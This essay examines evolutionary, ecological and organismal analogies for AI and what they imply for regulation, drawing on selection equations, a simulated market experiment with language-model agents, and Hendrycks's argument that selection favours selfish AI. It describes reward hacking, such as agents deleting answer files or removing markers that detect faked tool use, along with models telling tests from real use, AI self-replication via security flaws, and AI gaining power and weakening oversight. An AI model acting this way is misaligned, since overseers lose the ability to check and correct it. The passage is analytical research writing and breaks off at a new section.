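# AI as an evolving, self-organising or living thing: biological analogies and the policies built on expected unpredictability

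## What the biological comparisons claim and why they matter for policy

Writers on AI policy often borrow from biology. Some treat the development of AI as a kind of evolution. Others treat AI and the people who use it as a complex adaptive system, such as an economy or an ecosystem, in which many parts change their behaviour in response to one another and overall patterns arise without central direction. Still others compare a single AI model to an organism. Each comparison gives a reason to expect behaviour that nobody designed or foresaw, and each has advocates who use it to argue for particular rules.

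The difference between a bridge and a fishery illustrates the policy question. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will behave from its materials, shape and load, so an official can write a standard, check the drawings against it and approve the bridge before anyone drives across. A fishery manager cannot count the fish, and their numbers depend on the weather, food and how many boats went out last year. In *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, Walters and Hilborn (1975) started from that ignorance and worked out how a manager should vary the catch, partly to learn how the stock responds. Walters later defined the system to include the fishermen and bureaucrats as well as the fish.

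Practitioners call this approach adaptive management, and it is harder than it sounds. Ana Parma, a fisheries scientist, warns that people tend to underestimate uncertainty and trust their forecasting models too much. *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* reviews more than 100 attempts to manage natural resources by deliberate experiment, and in most of them nobody ran the experiment.

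A regulator who thinks of AI as being like a bridge will ask for tests and a certificate before release, while one who thinks of it as being like a fishery will ask for monitoring and the power to change the rules later. The certificate means little if AI is really more like a fishery. Treating AI as a fishery when it is more like a bridge excuses developers from calculations they could have done.

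### How developers make, test and copy a model

A present-day AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of many simple processing units influences the others. Developers don't write the weights by hand. They choose the arrangement of the units, collect text, images or other data, and then run gradient descent, a method that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce measured error (for a language model, typically the error in predicting the next piece of text). In a second phase, called post-training, developers make the raw model usable, for instance by rewarding the answers they prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

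Developers then test the model with examinations and practical tasks, and try to provoke it into harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once people are using it. Unlike a bridge under a load test, a model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and this has become more common.

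The finished file can be copied exactly, at almost no cost compared with training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, running many identical copies that they can alter or switch off. Others publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the "open-weight" model, train it slightly further for their own purposes and share the result. The developer cannot recall the published model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

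An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task through a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents are quickly becoming more powerful and more common, and that they often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model does as a chatbot. A model's behaviour can therefore change with the set-up around it even when its weights stay the same.

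So AI partly fits both pictures. A developer can read every weight in a model, store an exact copy and run the same test a thousand times, while a fisheries manager cannot inspect, copy or retest a cod population in this way. But reading the weights does not tell the developer what the model will do, because researchers understand little about how the model works internally.

### A lineage, a network or an individual

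The three biological comparisons concern different objects, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The evolutionary comparison is a claim about which versions in a model's lineage multiply and why. The lineage includes successive versions of the model, the copies people make of each, and their modified descendants. A single stored model does not evolve in this sense, however strangely it behaves.

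Calling AI a complex adaptive system is a claim about a network of models, agents, users, companies and officials that all react to one another. The claim could be true even in a month when no developer released anything new, because users and agents would still be adjusting to each other's behaviour.

The organism comparison is about an individual, either one trained model or one running agent. People who make it usually mean that the model or agent has an internal organisation that grew during training without anyone designing it, so a zoologist's methods might suit it better than an engineer's. Some also claim, for instance, that the model or agent maintains itself or has interests.

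Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. If competition between companies decides which models spread, it does not follow that any given model will try to preserve itself. Similarly, a laboratory may be able to test a single AI agent usefully even if the whole market for agents is hard to forecast. A writer may be able to justify moving from one claim to the other in either case, but must give a further argument for doing so.

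### How an analogy works as an argument

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, treats analogy as a matter of shared relations. Two things can be analogous without looking alike, as long as their parts stand in the same relations to one another. Such a likeness encourages people to draw inferences from the familiar case to the unfamiliar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the resulting argument in a simple form. A familiar source and a less familiar target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one.

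Calling the conclusion of an analogy plausible may mean very little. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well be inhabited. The philosopher Mary Hesse later distinguished the horizontal relations in an analogy, which are the similarities between source and target, from the vertical relations, which connect the features within each. Reid had many horizontal similarities but little evidence for the vertical relations, such as that turning on an axis or having a moon makes a planet fit to live on.

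An analogy proved more successful in 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing a compound with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. He saw that it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine, and guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on animals, and eventually on people, showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy helped him choose what to test, but the evidence came from the tests.

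For AI, the source might be natural selection and the target the development of models. In both, variants differ and some leave more copies than others. Evolution has produced many things that nobody planned, so perhaps AI development will too. The strength of that inference depends on the vertical relation, which here is the link between how evolution works and its unplanned results. If those results come from blind variation (new variants arise without regard to whether they will help), the inference is weaker wherever engineers propose changes because they expect them to help. If they come from selection favouring whatever passes the test, including things the tester did not have in mind, the engineers' foresight matters less. Listing more similarities between evolution and AI development will not show which explanation is right.

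People also make the comparisons with very different degrees of commitment. A metaphor, such as calling AI a wild animal, suggests an attitude but commits the speaker to almost no specific claim. An analogy, which can be stronger or weaker, uses one case to predict or explain something about the other. A literal claim applies a biological theory directly to AI, without relying on resemblance. The theory of natural selection, for example, applies to any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies because of those traits, whether or not they have cells or DNA. If AI models meet these conditions, they evolve, whether or not they are like animals in any other way. A literal claim is useful because it can be plainly false, but it establishes only what the theory covers, which in this case is a change in the make-up of a population. Showing that the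 members of that population are selfish or unpredictable would take further argument.

Darwin argued by analogy in the opposite direction, from the familiar practice of breeding domestic animals and plants to nature. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that this comparison, together with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". He thought the real support came from the large number of facts it explained.

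### Where the biological comparisons sit among the others

Biology is one of many sources of comparisons for AI. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law and AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies that experts, officials and the public had used, from a "black box" to "the new electricity". He sorted them into five categories: what AI is (essence), how it works (operation), how people relate to it (relation), what they use it for (function) and what side effects it has (impact). The biological analogies fall into the first three categories.

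| Comparison | What it is about | Maas's category | What it brings to a policymaker's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary process | A lineage | Operation | Novel or unpredictable results; "perverse" solutions that earn a reward without doing the intended job |
| Complex adaptive system | A network | Operation | Unpredictability, emergent effects, critical thresholds, accidents that arise in normal operation |
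| Organism | An individual | Essence | Ecological "messiness"; the study of machine behaviour as biologists study animals |
| Animal | An individual | Relation | Partial autonomy, protection from abuse, liability for harm |
| "Mind children" | Humanity and its creations | Relation | Parental duties; humanity as a good or bad example |
| Next evolutionary stage | A lineage that includes humans | Relation | The long course of history and duties towards a successor |

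Unpredictability appears in the first two rows but not the third. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's work, contrasts "organism" with "black box". "Black box" implies that nobody can understand the system, while "organism" presents its development and mechanism as things that people can discover and explain. Saying "AI is like an organism, so we cannot know what it will do" is therefore only one of two ways to use the comparison. "Organism" also falls in the middle of Oster, McCaleb and Mishra's scale of AI metaphors. According to *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent studies, the scale runs from tool through system and organism to human, superhuman and mythical being, with anxiety about control rising along the way.

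Maas argues that metaphors affect policy at five stages. First, they shape what people invent. In the 1950s, Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine, and Soviet research turned from thinking machines to the management of large systems. Second, metaphors shape which disciplines study a technology's effects, and third, which of those effects reach the regulatory agenda. Fourth, they influence the choice of remedy, as when officials who call AI a "product" turn to product-safety law, which may overlook risks that arise during development. Fifth, they appear in statutes and court cases. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models collage tools, and critics replied that a better comparison would be an inspector who measures every artwork.

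Most of this evidence comes from case histories, many of them about other technologies, and it is difficult to tell from a case history whether a metaphor caused a policy or was only used to present it. Experiments on this question exist, but their lessons are mixed. The American military's description of "cyberspace" as a domain like land or sea coincided with a larger military role in network security and the creation of US Cyber Command, but the military might have wanted that role anyway. Only one of Maas's three cases from AI law involves an animal. In that case, lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, with different legal consequences each time.

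Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable to a purpose. That seems right for metaphors meant to direct attention, but it is too lenient for the comparisons in the first two rows of the table, because people use those to make predictions, which can fail. A picture of the technology matters more once it is written into law. Maas cites the American export limits of the 1990s on "high-performance computers", which set thresholds as if computing were far more static than it was.

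### From Butler to Holland

The evolutionary comparison is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Samuel Butler, later a novelist, read *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand and published a dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper in 1862. The next year he sent the same paper a letter signed "Cellarius", *Darwin Among the Machines*, which traced a "mechanical kingdom" from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. Butler wrote that watches descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might drive them extinct. He described the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ, left over from a base on which the pipe once stood.

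Butler wrote that usefulness to people had played the role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals, which makes his process a form of breeding. He also thought that machines would depend on people to reproduce, at least until they developed reproductive organs of their own. In his account, machines come to rule without having to want anything, because people gain from each improvement and so keep adding to the machines' power and spend more and more of their lives tending them. His policy was to destroy every machine immediately. He made his argument impossible to refute by adding that if people could not do this, it only showed that their servitude had already begun.

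Samuel Butler did not mean the theory seriously. After expanding it into a chapter of his novel *Erewhon*, he wrote to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*) that it was "obviously absurd" and that he had wanted to show "how easy it is to be plausible". His hidden target was Joseph Butler's theological work *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). The founding text of the genre is therefore, by his own account, a parody of reasoning by analogy. This does not refute later versions, which rest on different facts, but it is a fair warning that ingenuity alone can make such an analogy seem plausible.

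Alan Turing (1950) used the comparison as a practical method. He thought programming an adult mind directly would take far too much work, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine is the hereditary material, changes to it are mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because the experimenter need not wait for random mutations. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

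Turing also observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able "to some extent" to predict its behaviour. Opacity and unpredictability are separate properties, but many later arguments from biology treat them as one.

In the 1960s the American computer scientist John Holland invented genetic algorithms, which search for solutions to problems using a procedure modelled on evolution. They keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the better ones more often, and recombine and randomly alter the copies before scoring them again. In *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975, reissued in 1992), Holland applied a single formal framework to genetics, economics, game-playing and the central nervous system. According to *Adaptive Computation*, an account of his legacy, he saw the same problem in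 all such fields: populations of agents must keep drawing information from an uncertain, changing environment and use it to do better. The account acknowledges that researchers still dispute how far his principles govern the behaviour of adaptive systems.

In the early 1980s Holland joined a small group, mostly physicists, whose discussions helped define the mission of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre devoted to complexity. There the emphasis shifted from lineages to networks. Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems* summarises a 1992 essay that contrasts bridges and aircraft wings, which equations describe well, with economies, ecologies, immune systems and brains, which are harder to model because they keep reorganising their own parts. Holland (1993) added computer networks to the list. He said that the common label reflected an intuition, shared at the institute, that general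 principles govern all such systems and point to ways of solving their problems.

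## Natural selection defined, and which parts of AI development meet its conditions

Natural selection is a much narrower idea than adaptation in Holland's sense, and people can check whether AI undergoes it. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions in 1970, and *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, applies them to AI. Members of a population must differ in form or behaviour (variation). Different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation). Parents who leave many descendants must tend to have offspring who do too (heredity).

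Many populations meet only some of these conditions. Some computer viruses spread much further than others, but most copy themselves without mutating, so their spread produces no new variants. A herd that loses half its members to lightning may look different afterwards, but not because the survivors' traits helped them survive.

The conditions for natural selection do not specify who does the copying. A cold virus needs a cell's machinery to make copies and modern wheat needs farmers, yet both evolve. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help. That may be a reasonable condition for replacing humanity, but it is stricter than natural selection requires.

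The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and that this makes the risk from AI a question of degree rather than speculation. Whether selection would make AI systems selfish is a separate question. Satisfying the conditions shows less than it seems to, because they are easy to meet. It is more useful to know how much of a change is due to selection and what the selection favours.

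### How much of a change is due to selection

In the early 1970s the American scientist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of a trait in a parent, z̄ is its average across all parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A parent leaves w copies, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a parent's value and the average value among its copies. E means an average over all parents.

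In an invented example, four AI agents use 200, 300, 300 and 400 words to answer a question, and leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies respectively. The average is 300 words, and the covariance between word count and number of copies is −50. If the copies are exact, the next generation averages 250 words. If every copy is instead 20 words longer than its parent, the second term is +20 and the average falls only to 270. Someone who saw only the two averages would then underestimate the selection, because the changes made in copying partly offset it.

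The equation is true of any population by definition, so it can be used for prediction only if its inputs are known. But it separates two things that writers on AI evolution often conflate. The first term covers which variants people or circumstances favour. The second covers how a trait changes between parent and copy, including any deliberate improvements.

Selection on one trait can also move another. Breeders and biologists predict such effects with a formula associated with the biologist Russell Lande:

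Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ is now a list of changes, one for each trait. G is a table of the population's heritable variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. β, the selection gradient, gives the effect of each trait on success when the other traits stay fixed. The formula assumes that copying is unbiased, so the second term of Price's equation is zero.

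Suppose there are two traits, length of answer and accuracy, each with a genetic variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. Selection favours short answers and ignores accuracy, so β is (−0.5, 0). Then:

Change in length = (1 × −0.5) + (0.8 × 0) = −0.5

Change in accuracy = (0.8 × −0.5) + (1 × 0) = −0.4

Accuracy falls almost as much as length, although nobody selected against it, because the variants that give short answers also tend to give inaccurate ones. The population inherits both traits together.

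### A market in which nobody paid for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with real large language models (LLMs) in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it sees a question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as 60494 × 65125 − 15306 × 43936.

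Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer it submitted. In the accuracy condition, it paid a fine of 500 if the answer was wrong. In the token condition, there was no fine for wrong answers, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the same model rewrite that agent's system prompt "with variation", and gave the rewritten prompt to a new agent.

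To break even under these rules, an agent had to answer four out of five questions correctly in the first market, or keep its answers to 100 tokens or fewer in the second. The agents started at 37% accuracy and a little over 300 tokens per answer, so an average agent in either market would be expected to go bankrupt in about five rounds. The agents could not adjust their answers to avoid this, because they had no access to the rules, feedback or memory. The model that rewrote their prompts had no access to the rules either.

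Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. When the market priced accuracy, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it priced tokens, average length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts in the accuracy market contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

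A third condition had no payments. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with mutated copies of randomly chosen parents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and length from 310 tokens to 383. Neither change was statistically significant with only ten runs, but the researchers could not rule out a mutation bias, in which the model tends to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage longer and more careful answers. In Price's equation, random removal makes the first term zero on average, so any consistent drift must come from the second.

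Given this control, the 94% should be compared with the neutral condition's 67% rather than the starting 37%, and the difference is still significant. The accuracy market's rise in length, from 312 tokens to 443, was not distinguishable from neutral drift, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute it to selection. The collapse in the token market is the more secure finding, because selection lowered accuracy while neutral drift, if anything, raised it. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, on cooperation among AI agents over ten generations, had no neutral condition.

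Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. The link therefore comes from the model, which does sums better when it writes out its working, and not from either market. The figure is close to the 0.8 in the worked example, but it is a correlation between observed behaviours. Pilgrim and colleagues did not estimate G or a selection gradient.

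Their experiment used one model and one kind of problem, after a pilot in which they adjusted some settings. The agents never traded or communicated, and the two markets differed in two rules instead of one. They describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic score. They also built the market to satisfy Lewontin's conditions. The experiment therefore shows that a few simple rules are enough for selection to work on AI agents, but it doesn't establish whether existing markets have such rules. They chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that written working improves a model's answers, so the collapse had a known explanation. They worry that other traits may be linked in ways nobody has noticed yet.

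### Six cases against the conditions

In practice, checking Lewontin's conditions means finding out what varies, what the copies inherit and who decides which of them succeed.

| Case | What varies | What the copies inherit | Who or what decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms | Candidate solutions | Recombined and altered solutions | A score that a programmer wrote |
| Tierra | Small self-copying programs | Program code, with random errors | Competition for memory and processing time |
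| Promptbreeder | Prompts, and instructions for rewriting them | Text | Performance on tasks that people chose |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | The agent's code, with a proposed change | Coding tests that people chose |
| Families of open models | Fine-tuned and combined models | Weights | Users who download, alter and republish |
| Successive commercial releases | Products | Designs, data and methods, sometimes weights | Companies and their customers |

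Genetic algorithms meet all three conditions because their programmers build them to. The programmers also write the scoring rule, but that does not guarantee the result they intended. *The artificial life lesson* describes how GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to software, handled a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file.

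The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990 as a closed world inside a computer, where small programs copied themselves and competed for space, with no score to exploit. Some of their descendants became parasites, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. *The artificial life lesson* treats these as a different kind of result from GenProg's tricks, because nobody had specified a goal. Tierra is the clearest case here of selection without anyone choosing what survives, although Ray wrote the first self-copying program and its world's rules.

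Promptbreeder, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolves prompts for language models. A language model rewrites the prompts, the system tests them on a set of problems, and the better ones leave more descendants. The instructions for rewriting also evolve, but the measure of success stays fixed. Pilgrim and colleagues class Promptbreeder as a deliberate, engineered search for a specified result.

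The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to whole agents that write software. According to Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, the system repeatedly picks one agent from its population and instructs a language model to make one change that will improve the agent's coding. It then tests the new version. Since the agents are programs for editing code, an improvement may also make them better at making the next one. The variation is directed, because the language model is instructed to make a change that helps.

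The fixed test limits such systems, because an agent that has learned everything the test can measure gains nothing by improving further. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the test evolves and gets harder as the agent improves. People designed that procedure, but they no longer set in advance the exact standard a later agent must meet.

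Families of open models are harder to judge. Developers publish models on the website Hugging Face for others to download. Users who fine-tune an open-weight model, or train it further, can publish the result there as its descendant. Others publish adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that attach to an existing model, or merges, which combine the weights of several models. A merge has more than one parent, so branches of the family tree can join as well as split. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the proposal to treat adapters, fine-tunes and merges as genetic material, and want developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent.

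Variation and heredity are clear enough in these families, but differential propagation is less clear. Some models have far more descendants than others, though a model may be popular because of a famous publisher or an early release date. Selection on the model's own traits requires that those traits affect how often people copy it and that its descendants inherit them, which download counts cannot establish.

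Commercial releases fit the conditions more loosely. Boudry and Friederich accept that products in a market vary, that new ones descend from old ones, and that buyers keep some lines going while others die out. But they point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself; people at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5. A new model trained from scratch may inherit its predecessor's methods and data but none of its weights. There are also few leading models, so chance has much more influence than it does in a population of bacteria.

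### From paradigm to marginal cases

A yes-or-no test puts Tierra in the same class as a company's product line. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a finer classification called Darwinian spaces. He placed each population in an abstract space whose dimensions are different ways of being more or less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich list several of these dimensions, including how faithfully members copy their traits and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which is roughly how often a small change in a variant makes only a small change in its success. It also matters whether specialised parts do the reproducing, as eggs and sperm do.

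In paradigm cases of natural selection, populations vary widely, pass on their variations faithfully but not perfectly, and improve by small steps. Marginal cases fall short in some way. For example, slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body. Empires grow at different rates, but nobody can say exactly when one reproduces.

AI development is unusual on these dimensions. Biological copying produces variation by itself, because even after repair, DNA picks up to one error for every ten billion base pairs copied. A computer can copy a model exactly, so nearly all the variation in the cases above comes from people who introduce it deliberately or programs designed to do so. Tierra is the main exception. Boudry and Friederich note that future AI systems might instead vary through simple copying errors, and that Hendrycks does not say which he expects.

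In paradigm cases of natural selection, traits pass only from parents to offspring, whereas AI companies also borrow ideas from their competitors, much as bacteria take up genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. That is right for lineages of models, because a good idea can spread without its original owner outcompeting anyone. But the ideas themselves are still copied, and a training technique that every laboratory adopts leaves more copies than one that nobody uses. Borrowing may only mean that techniques are a better unit of selection than models.

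Boudry and Friederich consider the role of intelligent direction the most important dimension. Intelligence can guide which variants are proposed and which are selected, and they think selection matters more. A breeder who decides which animals reproduce can steer a population even when the variation is random.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their account rests on the difference between a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria of success and control copying, and an ecosystem scenario, in which competition in an open environment determines which variants succeed and humans do not control copying. Boudry and Friederich had earlier called the first domestication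 and the second going feral. A domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality as people have bred dogs to fight.

Müller and colleagues say that some current methods are moving gradually towards the ecosystem scenario, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that its agents are selected to reproduce largely by their results on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. People chose both tests, and no agent reproduces outside the experiment. On the definitions both sides use, he is right about this case, because an open-ended search for variants does not create an ecosystem scenario if people still decide which ones to keep.

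The dispute over open models is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues say that open models are easy to copy and that many users and competitors influence which ones succeed, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that people who select models are still acting as breeders, even when there are many of them. Medieval farmers developed their crop varieties through many separate and often unconscious decisions, without a central programme.

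Both have a point, because each scenario combines two conditions that can occur separately. Open models fit the breeder scenario in that people choose which ones to use and modify, but nobody controls the copying once the weights are public, as in the ecosystem scenario. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for the intermediate case in animals and plants, where people keep the specimens they like best without meaning to change the breed. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market resembles unconscious selection in one respect, because the researchers wrote the rules and ran the copying but did not set out to reward agents that are bad at arithmetic.

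According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues argue that farmers have bred animals for traits that do not affect human control, while developers will select AI for intelligence, which may affect it. In terms of the two-trait formula, they are claiming that intelligence may covary with resistance to control. Boudry doubts that the two go together, and neither side estimates the covariance.

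Copying without human permission would amount to evolution only if the copies also varied, inherited their differences and succeeded or failed because of them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this replication is not yet a consequence of evolution, though it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh suggest checking an AI system and its surroundings for five properties. Three are close to Lewontin's conditions: lasting inheritance, a source of variation and selection pressures. The other two, autonomous replication and access to outside resources such as cloud computers, affect whether humans could still control the process.

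### When variation is directed and learning is inherited

Copies of a fine-tuned model inherit what it learned, because the learning is in the weights, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. If an AI system or an engineer can also propose changes that are likely to help, the population does not have to rely on random changes to improve. Both effects enter through the second term of Price's equation, which was +20 in the example of the four agents.

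Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much difference this makes. In their model each individual chooses one of two actions, taking the first with probability f. In each generation only one action pays, the same one for everybody, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. The first action pays with probability p. A lineage that always chose the same action would die out the first time it failed, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one that divides its bets in the same proportion as the environment, with f equal to p. Any other lineage loses growth in each generation, on average, equal to:

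p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way, and the rest behave in the old way. Under Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the rare lineage outgrows the common one. Under Lamarckian evolution, the common lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation and passing the improvement on. Under agent-directed evolution, the common lineage first tries one or more variants, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning continues from there. The Darwinian population takes about 145 generations to cut its lost growth to 1% of the initial value. The Lamarckian population takes about 22, and the agent-directed one takes only 6.2, even if it tries just one variant each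 time.

These figures depend on some generous assumptions. The model has no mutation, so the Darwinian population adapts only as a very rare type multiplies, and it would never adapt if that type were absent. The model also assumes that learning and search always move in the right direction. With these numbers, Lamarckian evolution has the higher long-run rate only if a lineage closes more than about 7.8% of the gap in each generation, and the example uses 10%. The model shows that directed change can be much faster than selection alone, but the size of the advantage in real AI development is unknown.

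Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then approaches that target just as quickly as it would have approached the right one, its measured performance keeps improving, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. In their example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, one descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect when an agent had made up its use of a tool, without fixing the underlying fault.

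In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the evaluator's mistake because actual reproduction still depends on the real environment, but this can take a long time. If the evaluator aims for 0.55 when the right answer is 0.60, the long-run rate of correction under Lo and Zhao's formulas is about 0.01 per generation, while the agent approaches the wrong target at a rate of about 0.82. Correction also requires some individuals who already behave correctly and whom the evaluator has not misled.

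## Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

Lo and Zhao's misguided evaluator leaves a population worse at its job than it appears to be. Dan Hendrycks expects something more dangerous. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that selection will spread AI systems that act against human interests, even if most developers try to prevent it. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, so they undergo natural selection.
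2. Competition between companies, and between armed forces, makes that selection strong enough to weaken developers' safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, at people's expense.

Hendrycks argues that selection would probably make AI systems selfish. He says that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, but allows that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could stop it. His main critics accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they disagree with him about what competition does, what selection favours and what "selfish" means.

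### Selfishness without intentions

Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do, for behaviour that helps something propagate its own information, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. Neither animal has to understand what its behaviour achieves. Similarly, an AI system could act as if it were trying to spread, without wanting anything, if earlier versions that behaved that way left more copies.

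This definition is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly in this sense. The power loom would also count as selfish, because it spread at the expense of hand weavers, but people could easily switch it off. Even if successful AI systems will be selfish in this sense, it does not follow that they will resist control. The argument for that depends on the particular traits that Hendrycks expects to spread.

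"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" argues that selection could favor several selfish traits in AI systems. A system that a company has built into its daily work will tend to last longer than one it can easily do without. A system that gains money and influence will be better at its owner's tasks, so the owner is more likely to keep it. Trainers reward the answers they believe are right, so a system can do well by only appearing useful, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. Looser rules are also an advantage, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of an agent told never to break it, and some more.

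### Competition and the loss of oversight

In Hendrycks's scenario, people hand over control gradually, for ordinary commercial reasons. A company checks its AI system's work carefully at first, then drops the checks after months without finding a mistake. It replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as planning the next marketing campaign, and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. If AI systems then start developing their own successors, the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation.

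As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he points to the history of AI, in which performance rose at each step while people's understanding of what they had built declined. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, started with only the basic rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. Large language models acquire abilities that their developers did not plan, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

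This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will become selfish, since an opaque system may still do what its owner wants. Competition may also favour alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the race to release models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Newer models do score better on alignment tests, although the evaluation gap limits how reassuring those scores are.

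### Why cooperation might leave people out

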